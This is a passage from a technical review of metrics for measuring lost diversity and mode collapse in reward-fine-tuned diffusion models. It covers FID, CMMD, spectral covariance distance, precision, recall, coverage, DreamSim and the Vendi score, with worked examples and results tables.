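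which is lowest at $c = S/V$, below 1. Chen's two figures put this minimum at about 0.95. That also accounts for another of Chen's observations, that FID was nearly the same at $c = 0.8$ and $c = 1.1$, since these lie about equally far from the minimum. With only 200 images per set and 128 features, the problem was much worse. When Chen compared a mild contraction with a severe one, FID was higher for the severe one in only 27 of 100 trials.

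Sampling bias also complicates the use of base-model images as the reference. Jena and colleagues' base model scores zero because they compare its images with themselves. A second batch from the same model with new seeds would not score zero, and with about 2,000 images its FID could be as high as the 19.5 in Chen's test. As fine-tuning changes the images, they lose their seed-by-seed resemblance to the base model's, and some of this bias enters the score. Part of an early rise in FID may therefore come from sampling bias rather than a change in the distribution. Comparing a fresh batch of base-model images with the reference would show how large this part could be.

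### Different clouds with the same mean and covariance

Larger samples don't correct the errors caused by FID's Gaussian assumption. Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrated this in two dimensions by moving the four components of a Gaussian mixture apart while shrinking each one, so that the overall mean and covariance stayed the same. A single round cloud became four tight clusters, but the Fréchet formula gave a distance of zero throughout. They also applied three standard normality tests to the Inception features of 30,000 COCO images, and all three rejected normality with p-values of virtually zero.

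Reward fine-tuning could plausibly produce something like the four clusters if a model replaces a continuous range of images with a few fixed pictures. If those pictures are far enough apart, the covariance can stay the same. Chen tested a similar case with real image features, replacing them with two clusters that had the same mean and covariance. With 25,000 images per set, FID was 2.00 for the clusters and 1.99 for a second set of real images.

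In an even more extreme test, Chen started with 512 random images and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for other real photographs. Part of this gap comes from sampling bias, because the noise was fitted to the reference sample and the other photographs were not. Even so, the test shows that optimizing FID directly can produce a good score without producing realistic images.

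### Replacing the encoder

FID also depends on which differences Inception-v3 encodes. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues used heatmaps to find the parts of an image that most affect the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these parts were usually outside the person's face in portraits and tended to cover a single object in bedrooms. This is a serious weakness when using FID to detect style narrowing in faces.

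Stein and colleagues also studied realism in 2023, collecting 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 participants on whether an image was a real photograph or the output of one of 41 generators. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but GANs often had better FIDs. Lower diversity in the diffusion models did not explain this mismatch. Stein and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the Inception encoder and recommend replacing that encoder with DINOv2, which is trained on images without class labels. The resulting measure, FD-DINOv2, applies the same Fréchet formula to DINOv2 features, and in their comparison it resolved the disagreement with the human ratings.

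This is good evidence that DINOv2 is better for judging realism. But the participants judged one image at a time, so the study doesn't show that FD-DINOv2 is better at detecting mode collapse. FD-DINOv2 also has the same Gaussian assumption and sample-size bias as FID. Chen reproduced the matched-covariance failure with features from DINO, an earlier encoder in the same family.

### Replacing the distance as well

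Jayasumana and colleagues replace both parts of FID. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP features and a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares individual pairs of images:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are images from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ are images from the other. The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. The distance is large when images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set. It needs no Gaussian assumption and has an unbiased estimator. In the test with four clusters, it rose steadily as the clusters moved apart.

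CMMD also matched human preferences in a case where FID didn't. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the image generator Muse with a version that stopped refining its images early, using the same 1,633 prompts and seeds for both. Raters preferred the full version's image 92.5% of the time and the early-stopped version's 6.9% of the time. FID was worse for the full version (21.40 against 18.42), while CMMD was better (0.721 against 0.951). This comparison covers only one pair of models, which differed in image quality rather than variety.

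CMMD's sensitivity to a loss of variety depends on $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two images must be to count as different. With $\sigma = 1$, the squared MMD from the base model is 0.177 for the shifted saturation model and 0.249 for the shifted and narrowed one, a gap of 40%, compared with 9% for FID. With $\sigma = 10$, the gap is less than 1%.

CMMD uses $\sigma = 10$. If the CLIP vectors have length one, as is common, no two are more than 2 apart, so $k$ lies between 0.98 and 1. CMMD then depends almost entirely on the distance between the two mean vectors, and it responds to a loss of variety mainly when that loss also moves the mean. Jayasumana and colleagues found that the choice of $\sigma$ had little effect on their results, but those results concern quality and distortion rather than variety.

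CMMD's use of CLIP is another problem for reward fine-tuning because PickScore and HPSv2 also use CLIP. Training on these rewards probably changes images in ways that CLIP features reflect strongly, so a rise in CMMD could come largely from the intended change. For medical images, *M3-Score* (2026) points out a different limitation, that CLIP was trained on natural images.

Chen recently tested these families of distance, though not CMMD or FD-DINOv2 themselves. The experiments include KID, an MMD on Inception features with a different function $k$, and a new method called ZID. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected a change to real image features, with 200 images per set and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

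| Change | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features 5% closer to their mean | 8% | 6% | 97% |
| Features shifted in one direction | 67% | 97% | 91% |
| Two of ten image classes missing | 93% | 88% | 85% |

FID and KID detected missing classes well, but they detected a uniform loss of variety hardly more often than chance. Chen explains that with many features, narrowing makes images more similar within the generated set but less similar within the reference set than one would expect if the sets were mixed. MMD effectively adds these two changes, so they largely cancel. ZID also uses their difference, whose sign indicates whether the generated set is narrower or wider than the reference. On two diffusion models, ZID correctly identified the loss of diversity at a high guidance scale. Reward fine-tuning would be a harder test because it changes style and diversity together.

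### Spectral covariance distance

Jena and colleagues designed a measure specifically to avoid reference mismatch. Their spectral covariance distance discards the means and compares only the amounts of spread. It computes the eigenvalues of each set's covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's main directions, sorts them by size and adds up the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{SCD} = \sum_i \left(\lambda_i^{(1)} - \lambda_i^{(2)}\right)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LSCD} = \sum_i \left(\log \lambda_i^{(1)} - \log \lambda_i^{(2)}\right)^2.$$

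The logarithmic version, LSCD, compares ratios, so that the few largest variances don't dominate the result.

With one feature, the only eigenvalue is the variance. The shifted saturation model therefore has a spectral distance of 0 from the base model, while the narrowed one has an SCD of 0.25 and an LSCD of 0.48. Both metrics distinguish the two models, which FID does not. Jena and colleagues illustrate the same point with a tight cloud close to the base model and a wide one that has moved and rotated. FID is lower for the tight cloud, but the spectral distance is lower for the wide one.

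However, because SCD ignores shifts, it stays at zero even if fine-tuning damages every image in the same way. Because it ignores rotations, it doesn't depend on which features vary. Suppose the base model's images have a variance of 4 in pose and 1 in colour, and the fine-tuned model's have 1 in pose and 4 in colour. After sorting, both sets have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, so SCD is zero, although most of the variety in pose has gone. SCD also has no sign, so an increase in variance from 1 to 1.5 gives the same value as a decrease from 1 to 0.5.

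Small samples are a particular problem for the logarithmic version. Jena and colleagues used 2,000 images per model, fewer than the 2,048 Inception features, so at least 49 eigenvalues must be zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the result depends on how the calculation handles these eigenvalues.

The choice between FID and the spectral distance can change which method looks best. Scaling down the added LoRA weights weakens the effect of fine-tuning. In Jena and colleagues' tests with PickScore, this method was competitive on FID but had a larger spectral distance from the base model, especially with SDXL.

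### FID after reward fine-tuning

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) provide one of the fuller comparisons of FID with reward scores. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on HPSv2.1 or PickScore and compared four methods. ReFL uses the fine-tuned model for all 40 sampling steps. ReFL with AIG adds Jena and colleagues' Annealed Importance Guidance. Combined generation switches abruptly from the base model to the fine-tuned one partway through sampling. ImageReFL also switches, but trains the second model to improve partly noised real images. The table shows the results for training on HPSv2.1.

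| Base model and method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | FID | Within-prompt diversity | LSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 48.4 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 42.5 | 0.231 | 0.102 |
| SD 1.5, combined | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 39.8 | 0.220 | 0.123 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 39.9 | 0.220 | 0.129 |
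| SDXL, ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 45.3 | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| SDXL, ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 42.2 | 0.233 | 0.093 |
| SDXL, combined | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 29.0 | 0.232 | 0.059 |
| SDXL, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 31.7 | 0.212 | 0.061 |

FID and LSCD compare the output with 10,000 COCO images. Within-prompt diversity is the average distance between DINO features of images made from the same prompt. For both base models, plain ReFL has the highest training reward but the worst FID and the lowest within-prompt diversity. FID and diversity show the same pattern when the training reward is PickScore.

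This agreement does not hold among the other methods. With SDXL, AIG and combined generation have almost identical within-prompt diversity, but their FIDs are 42.2 and 29.0. The disagreement is even clearer in the runs trained on PickScore, where AIG raised SDXL's within-prompt diversity from 0.122 with plain ReFL to 0.206 but improved FID only from 47.0 to 46.5, a change about as large as the reported error. A developer who relied on FID would have missed most of the diversity gain. Of the two spectral distances, LSCD improved from 0.135 to 0.075 in the same comparison, while SCD worsened from 0.0179 to 0.0202.

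Sorokin and colleagues list FID as a diversity metric, though they note that it is insensitive to variation within a prompt. The table doesn't include the original base models, so it can't show how much fine-tuning changed FID. They do report that FID worsened as HPSv2.1 rose during a ReFL run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance also affects the comparison between methods, because they used it for the base model's steps but not for the fine-tuned model's.

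### FID and human preference

Evidence against treating a higher FID as a sign of harm appeared in 2023, before most of this work on reward fine-tuning. In an appendix to the SDXL paper, reprinted as *FID Assessment of Generative Text-Image Foundation Models*, Podell, English and colleagues compared SDXL with two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion on 10,000 COCO captions. Human raters clearly preferred SDXL, but it had the worst FID of the three. The appendix also cites a finding by Kirstain and colleagues, who built the Pick-a-Pic preference dataset, that models with more attractive images tended to have worse FIDs on COCO.

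Reference mismatch is one likely reason for the SDXL result, because COCO consists of ordinary snapshots, but it probably isn't the only one. In the Muse comparison, both versions generated the same content from the same seeds, and FID still gave the better score to the one that raters disliked. Stein and colleagues found a similar conflict when people judged realism against the training photographs, where a more polished style should bring no advantage. With the SDXL result alone, we can't separate the effect of style from the weaknesses of Inception.

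PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic preferences, so fine-tuning a model with PickScore as the reward should push it toward the kind of image that people liked and that FID on COCO penalised. FID may therefore rise early in a run, while the images are still improving. A rise is more worrying if the spread term accounts for much of it and the total variance has fallen, or if images from the same prompt have also become more alike.

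## Precision and recall computed from nearest neighbours

FID combines into a single score how far a model's images have moved from the reference set and how much variety they have lost. Precision and recall measure these more separately. Precision is high if the generated images resemble reference images, and recall is high if they cover the reference set's full range.

### Balls around images

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compute precision and recall from nearest neighbours. They encode each image as a vector using VGG-16, an image classifier, and centre a ball on each vector with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The balls are smaller where images are closer together, and their union approximates the region that the set occupies.

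Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the reference images and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ the generated ones, and write $B(\cdot)$ for an image's ball. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[y_j \in \bigcup_i B(x_i)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B(y_j)\Big].$$

Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one reference ball, and recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one generated ball.

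Suppose the reference set comes from the base model and fine-tuning causes mode collapse. The tuned images still lie within the base model's region, so precision stays high. But each tuned image now has near-copies beside it, which makes its nearest-neighbour ball tiny. Most base images lie outside all of these balls, so recall falls. If fine-tuning changes the style instead, the tuned images leave the base model's region, and both precision and recall tend to fall.

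Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked this pattern on StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces, by varying truncation, a sampling setting that pulls every face toward an average one. At full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the setting, recall rose and precision fell. Two StyleGAN setups had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all broken. Precision was much lower for the second. Truncation resembles mode collapse, but it doesn't retrain the network or introduce a new style, so it is an easier test than reward fine-tuning.

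### One stray image

To see how recall can go wrong, let each image be a single number and let $k = 1$. Suppose the base model's images are 0, 1, 10 and 11. Each image's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so the base balls cover −1 to 2 and 9 to 12.

After fine-tuning, the images are at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. All four lie inside the balls around the base images, so precision is 1. The balls around the fine-tuned images have radii of 0.2 or 0.3 and together cover −0.2 to 1.2. That range includes the base images at 0 and 1 but not those at 10 and 11, so recall is 0.5, which is reasonable for a model that has lost one of its two clusters.

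One stray image at 6, perhaps a botched picture unlike anything the base model makes, would change both scores. Its nearest neighbour is at 0.9, a distance of 5.1 away, so its ball runs from 0.9 to 11.1 and contains the base images at 10 and 11. Recall rises to 1, although the model still makes nothing near 10 or 11. Precision drops to 0.8 because the stray image lies outside every base ball.

This is a risk in reward fine-tuning because the same run can produce both near-copies and damaged images, and a few damaged images could hide the collapse.

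### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, avoid this problem by drawing balls only around the reference images. Their replacement for recall is coverage, the share of reference images whose own ball contains at least one generated image. Their replacement for precision is density, which counts how many reference balls each generated image falls into:

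$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } y_j \in B(x_i)\big], \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in B(x_i)\big].$$

For the example above, the four measures are as follows.

| Measure | Tuned images | With the stray at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.8 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Density | 2 | 1.6 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

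The stray doesn't affect coverage because none of the balls around the base images contains it. Naeem and colleagues saw the same difference with StyleGAN images of faces and bedrooms. When they added the most unusual 10% or so of the generated images to the rest, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Density is harder to interpret. A fresh sample from the base model has an expected density of exactly 1, but the collapsed model scores 2 because all its images sit where two base balls overlap. Density reaches its maximum, $N/k$, when every generated image lies inside every reference ball. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) reports densities of around 200 in high-dimensional tests where the two sets differed in spread. A developer who reads high density as high quality could therefore favour a collapsed model.

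Later work has found other problems with density. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) calls it unreliable as the number of samples grows. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) shows that unusual images in the reference set can inflate density, and limits the size of the balls to prevent this.

### When a kind of image becomes rare

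Mode collapse is usually gradual. A model may draw sleeping dogs less and less often before it stops altogether, and recall detects this decline poorly. Naeem and colleagues tested recall on a mixture of ten clusters, lowering the weight of nine together. Recall barely changed until the remaining cluster held 90% of the samples, and it dropped suddenly when the other nine disappeared. Coverage fell steadily throughout. They got the same result with handwritten digits when they made one digit increasingly common.

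This happens because a few images can cover a whole cluster. As a cluster thins out, its remaining images lie further apart and their balls grow. Once it has $k$ images or fewer, each ball extends into a neighbouring cluster, as the stray image's ball does.

Coverage depends on how often the model produces each kind of image. A base image goes uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours, among base and tuned images together, all come from the base set. Suppose the tuned model makes some kind of image $\rho$ times as often as the base model, without changing how it looks. With equally large samples, each neighbour then comes from the base set with probability of about $1/(1+\rho)$, so

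$$\text{coverage of that kind} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{(1+\rho)^k}.$$

With $k = 5$, coverage of a kind of image is 97% if its frequency hasn't changed, 87% if it has halved, 38% if it has dropped to a tenth and 5% if it has dropped to a hundredth. Coverage gives some warning before that kind of image vanishes, though it falls only slightly when the frequency first halves.

### Small changes in spread

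*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) shows that coverage also has a flaw, using reference points on the surface of a sphere and generated points on a second sphere with the same centre. In high dimensions, recall was near 0 when the generated sphere was slightly smaller than the reference sphere and near 1 when it was slightly larger. Coverage changed in the opposite direction, from high for the smaller sphere to low for the larger one.

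A rough calculation explains this. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. If the reference sphere has radius 1 and the generated sphere has radius $r$, the relevant distances are therefore about

- $\sqrt{2}$ between two reference points,
- $r\sqrt{2}$ between two generated points,
- $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ between a reference point and a generated point.

With a realistic number of samples, even nearest neighbours are not much closer than these distances, so the distances are also roughly the radii of the balls. At $r = 0.9$, a generated ball has a radius of about 1.27, but the reference points are 1.35 from its centre, so recall is 0. The reference balls have a radius of 1.41 and do contain generated points, so coverage is 1. At $r = 1.1$, recall is 1 and coverage is 0.

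Real images don't lie on a sphere, but Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed report consistent behaviour on face photographs and the CIFAR-10 dataset. Räisä and colleagues ran a related check with two Gaussians that differed only in standard deviation, and found that recall passed but coverage failed.

Recall and coverage therefore complement each other. If fine-tuning makes all of a model's images slightly more alike, recall may fall sharply while coverage hardly changes. FID also changes little in this case. If a whole kind of image disappears, coverage is more reliable because stray images can't inflate it. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed suggest reporting the smaller of the two. This was the only diversity measure to pass the sphere test of Räisä and colleagues, but it failed their tests for a difference in spread and for clusters that gradually disappear together. Reporting recall and coverage separately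 keeps more information than reporting only the smaller value.

### Choosing $k$ and the number of images

A larger $k$ means larger balls, which raises both precision and recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k = 3$ with 50,000 images per set because, in their tests, this usually kept the values away from 0 and 1. For coverage, $k$ can be chosen in a more principled way. If the two sets come from the same distribution, then $\rho = 1$ and the formula above gives an expected coverage of about $1 - 2^{-k}$, whatever the encoder or the number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues chose $k = 5$ with 10,000 images to keep this above 0.95, which gives 0.969. They found no comparably simple formula for recall.

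Studies of reward fine-tuning use far fewer images. Jena and colleagues use $k = 10$ with 2,000 images per model, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses $k = 10$ with 1,600. In the latter, each ball contains 0.6% of its set, about a hundred times the share in the original design. The same recall value may therefore mean quite different things in different papers. Räisä and colleagues found that sample size affected every precision and recall measure they tested, in many cases even at around 10,000 points. They conclude that none of these measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms.

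As with FID, one image per prompt isn't enough to detect mode collapse, because the balls then span the gaps between prompts. With 40 images per prompt and $k = 10$, an image's nearest neighbours can all come from its own prompt. But if a model repeats one picture 35 times and makes five unusual ones, those five get large balls, which may keep recall high.

### Recall after training on PickScore

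*Beyond the Dirac Delta* compares recall with other diversity measures across several fine-tuning methods. Each model generates 40 images for each of 40 prompts, always from the same seeds, and the paper measures recall against the base model's images. One set of experiments fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal names, and another fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on more complex scenes.

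The table shows part of the results for training on PickScore, which the paper rescales to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim diversity is the average squared distance between images from the same prompt, measured with an encoder tuned to human judgments of similarity. GRPO is the group-based method behind Flow-GRPO, and GARDO is the method of He and colleagues. DRIFT, the paper's own method, includes a reward for variety. CADS adds noise to the prompt's representation during sampling and requires no training.

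| Model and method | PickScore (rescaled) | Recall | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, base model | 0.265 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 79.0 |
| SD 1.5, CADS | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.781 | 83.2 |
| SD 1.5, DDPO | 0.585 | 0.223 | 0.397 | 39.2 |
| SD 1.5, GRPO | 0.593 | 0.199 | 0.380 | 36.9 |
| SD 1.5, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.295 | 0.415 | 43.7 |
| SD 1.5, GARDO | 0.618 | 0.267 | 0.457 | 42.1 |
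| SD 1.5, DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.297 | 0.570 | 44.9 |
| SD 3.5 M, base model | 0.173 | 1.000 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| SD 3.5 M, CADS | 0.157 | 0.696 | 0.687 | 75.7 |
| SD 3.5 M, GRPO | 0.735 | 0.069 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| SD 3.5 M, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
| SD 3.5 M, GARDO | 0.854 | 0.139 | 0.444 | 43.1 |
| SD 3.5 M, DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.172 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.199, DreamSim diversity from 0.748 to 0.380 and the Vendi score from 79.0 to 36.9. Every method that fine-tunes the model caused a large loss of variety on all three measures.

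Recall and DreamSim diversity differ more on which method loses the least variety. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GARDO has higher DreamSim diversity than GRPO with a KL penalty but lower recall. DRIFT's DreamSim diversity is 37% higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty, yet their recalls are nearly equal. DRIFT has an advantage on DreamSim because it trains on DreamSim distances, but it also scores 30% higher on a similar measure that uses CLIP, so its extra variety seems real. Much of that variety probably lies outside the base model's range. DRIFT also reached a far higher PickScore, so it may have moved further from the base model's style. Recall and FID both penalise this kind of reference mismatch, as Jena and colleagues point out.

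Similarly, the two base models have almost the same DreamSim diversity after GRPO (0.380 and 0.376), but recall is 0.199 for one and 0.069 for the other. Precision could help explain the gap by showing whether the images stayed within the base model's range, but the paper doesn't report it.

The paper does report FID, using larger sets of 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It again uses the base model's images as the reference. The models in the table below were trained on PickScore.

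| Method | SD 1.5: FID | Recall | DreamSim diversity | SD 3.5 M: FID | Recall | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.649 |
| CADS | 8.3 | 0.653 | 0.777 | 5.8 | 0.598 | 0.691 |
| GRPO | 23.7 | 0.220 | 0.414 | 47.3 | 0.081 | 0.361 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 18.1 | 0.336 | 0.472 | 42.4 | 0.117 | 0.394 |
| GARDO | 24.1 | 0.264 | 0.467 | 37.6 | 0.105 | 0.449 |
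| DRIFT | 22.1 | 0.339 | 0.627 | 36.3 | 0.181 | 0.459 |

GRPO's FID is twice as high on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is consistent with a larger shift causing the lower recall, though the two experiments also used different prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID is a poor guide to diversity. DRIFT's images are about 50% more diverse than GRPO's by DreamSim, but its FID is only slightly better. GRPO with a KL penalty has a better FID than DRIFT, although its images are much less varied. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT beats GRPO with a KL penalty on all three measures. Recall was also more informative than FID when Jena and colleagues scaled down the added LoRA weights, because recall was low even though FID was competitive.

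### Recall and new kinds of image

In both experiments, CADS produces more varied images than the base model, as measured by DreamSim and the Vendi score. Yet its recall on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only 0.661, which, taken at face value, means it has lost about a third of the base model's range.

A tuned model can have low recall and still produce varied images, because recall gives no credit for new kinds of image. Suppose the base model's images are represented by the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the tuned model's by 0, 1, 20, 21, 30 and 31. The tuned model has three clusters instead of two, but its recall is 0.5 because it makes nothing near 10 or 11. If it also made those two images, its recall would be 1. Recall therefore falls when new kinds of image replace some of the base model's, but doesn't rise when they are added to the base model's full range. For a developer who wants varied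 output, low recall is a reason to check diversity within the tuned set before concluding that the model has collapsed.

### The noise floor

Another possible explanation for the CADS result involves the base model's perfect score. A recall of exactly 1.000 and an FID of exactly 0.00 strongly suggest that the paper compared one set of base images with itself, as Jena and colleagues did. Recall would then be 1 even if the base model had already collapsed, because every image lies at the centre of its own ball.

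As with FID, a second sample made with new seeds would score worse. Four more images from the example's two clusters might be at 0.2, 0.5, 10.3 and 10.5. Both clusters are present, but the balls around them have radii of 0.2 or 0.3 and contain only one of the original four images. Recall is therefore 0.25, while coverage is 1.

Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, while coverage was 0.97. The sphere calculation helps explain the low precision and recall. When the two distributions match, the distance between the sets is about the same as the radius of the balls, so small random differences determine which points fall inside.

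The recall of 0.67 for identical Gaussians is close to the 0.661 for CADS. This may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different data and settings, but it means the CADS result isn't good evidence of a loss. A fresh base sample might score 0.70. CADS would then have lost almost nothing, and GRPO's fall to 0.199 would be a drop of 0.50 instead of 0.80. If a fresh base sample scores anywhere near that, GRPO's loss is too large to be sampling noise alone, and the other measures confirm it.

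One can find the noise floor for recall by generating a second set of images from the base model, with the same prompts and number of images but new seeds, and computing its recall against the first set. Repeating this a few times shows how much recall varies by chance. A tuned model's recall is weak evidence of lost diversity unless it falls clearly below that range.

The tuned models should also use different seeds from the reference set. With shared seeds, recall starts close to 1 and falls toward the noise floor as each image grows less like the base model's image from the same seed, even if the model's outputs remain just as varied. In a plot of recall against training steps, this decline could look like an early sign of collapse.

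## Pairwise perceptual diversity and the Vendi score

Recall depends on the sample of base-model images used as the reference. Pairwise diversity doesn't need a reference, because it compares a model's images only with each other. For each prompt, one generates several images with different seeds, measures the distance between every two of them and takes the average. The final score is the average over all prompts:

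$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\;\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i^c, x_j^c).$$

Here $C$ is the set of prompts, $n$ is the number of images per prompt and $d$ is a distance between two images. With 12 images, each prompt has 66 pairs. If every seed gives the same picture, the prompt contributes zero, so mode collapse directly lowers the score. Style narrowing lowers it only if the shared style also makes images from the same prompt more alike.

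Unlike FID, the average pairwise distance has no sample-size bias. Its expected value is the same for 12 images as for 1,000, although the smaller sample gives a noisier estimate. Using the same seeds for the base and fine-tuned models doesn't bias it either, because each average includes only pairs of images from the same model.

### What the distances respond to

The result depends heavily on the choice of $d$. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, one of the most common choices. LPIPS passes both images through a network such as AlexNet, an image classifier, and compares the internal activations at matching positions, using weights fitted to human judgments. People made those judgments by choosing which of two distorted versions of a 64×64-pixel photograph patch was closer to the original. The distortions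 included blur, noise, colour shifts and compression. The team used small patches to focus on low-level similarity.

LPIPS is well suited to comparing a photograph with a damaged copy of itself. For two separately generated images, the LPIPS distance mainly reflects differences in colours, textures and where they appear in the frame. A picture of a dog and its mirror image can therefore have a large LPIPS distance, although a viewer would see the same dog.

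CLIP and DINO instead turn the whole image into one vector, and the usual distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it responds strongly to what captions mention, such as the subject. DINO learned from images alone. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) compared the images that were most similar under each distance. LPIPS matched images mainly by low-level features such as background colour, while OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, matched them mostly by the type of object.

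The DreamSim distance, which the same paper introduced, is a compromise between these. Fu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 100,000 triplets of images, each from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People chose which of two images was more similar to the third, and the team kept the 20,019 triplets that at least six people judged unanimously. They then fine-tuned a combination of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP on these choices. The combination agreed with people on 90.8% of held-out triplets before fine-tuning and 96.2% afterwards.

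DreamSim depends more on the foreground than on the background. It is more sensitive to colour than DINO or OpenCLIP, and flipping an image has little effect on it. Its training data closely resemble the task here, since the images in each triplet came from the same prompt. But the 96.2% applies only to triplets on which people were unanimous. It also measures only whether DreamSim puts two distances in the right order, so halving the DreamSim distance doesn't necessarily make images look half as different.

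The measured loss of diversity can depend considerably on which distance is used. Kang and colleagues compared methods that optimise the aesthetic score with a limited number of reward evaluations. PPO with a KL penalty had a DreamSim diversity of 0.44, against 0.24 for one version of SEIKO, a method that follows the gradient of a learned approximation to the reward. Their LPIPS diversities were 0.47 and 0.36. That version of SEIKO was 45% less diverse than PPO by DreamSim but only 23% less diverse by LPIPS. Another version of SEIKO had a mean DreamSim diversity of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs, so the diversity of a single run can be far from the method's average.

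Papers also use different formulas under similar names. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* averages squared DreamSim distances, while other papers average cosine distances. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so a set of images with a diversity of 0.3 under the cosine formula would have a diversity of 0.6 under the squared one.

### What an average distance misses

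For cosine distance, a short calculation shows which property of the images the average measures. Let $z$ be an image's vector, scaled to length one. The expected distance between two independent images from the same prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[1 - z \cdot z'] = 1 - \|\mathbb{E}[z]\|^2.$$

The average pairwise distance depends only on the length of the mean feature vector and equals the total variance of the features. Two sets can therefore have the same average distance even if one contains many duplicates and the other contains none.

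The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, can distinguish such sets. It starts from a matrix $K$ of similarities, where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$ and each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which cosine similarity guarantees. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

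$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they can be treated like the shares of different species in a population, and the score is an effective number of distinct images. If all the images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0 and the score is 1. If every pair of different images has similarity 0, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

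The table compares three sets of four images. In the first two sets, the similarity between two images is 1 if they share both subject and colour, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. In the third, every pair has a similarity of 1/3. Distance is one minus similarity.

| Four images | Mean distance | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue castle twice, orange teapot twice | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
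| blue castle, orange castle, blue teapot, orange teapot | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 2.83 |
| four images, all equally different | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.46 |

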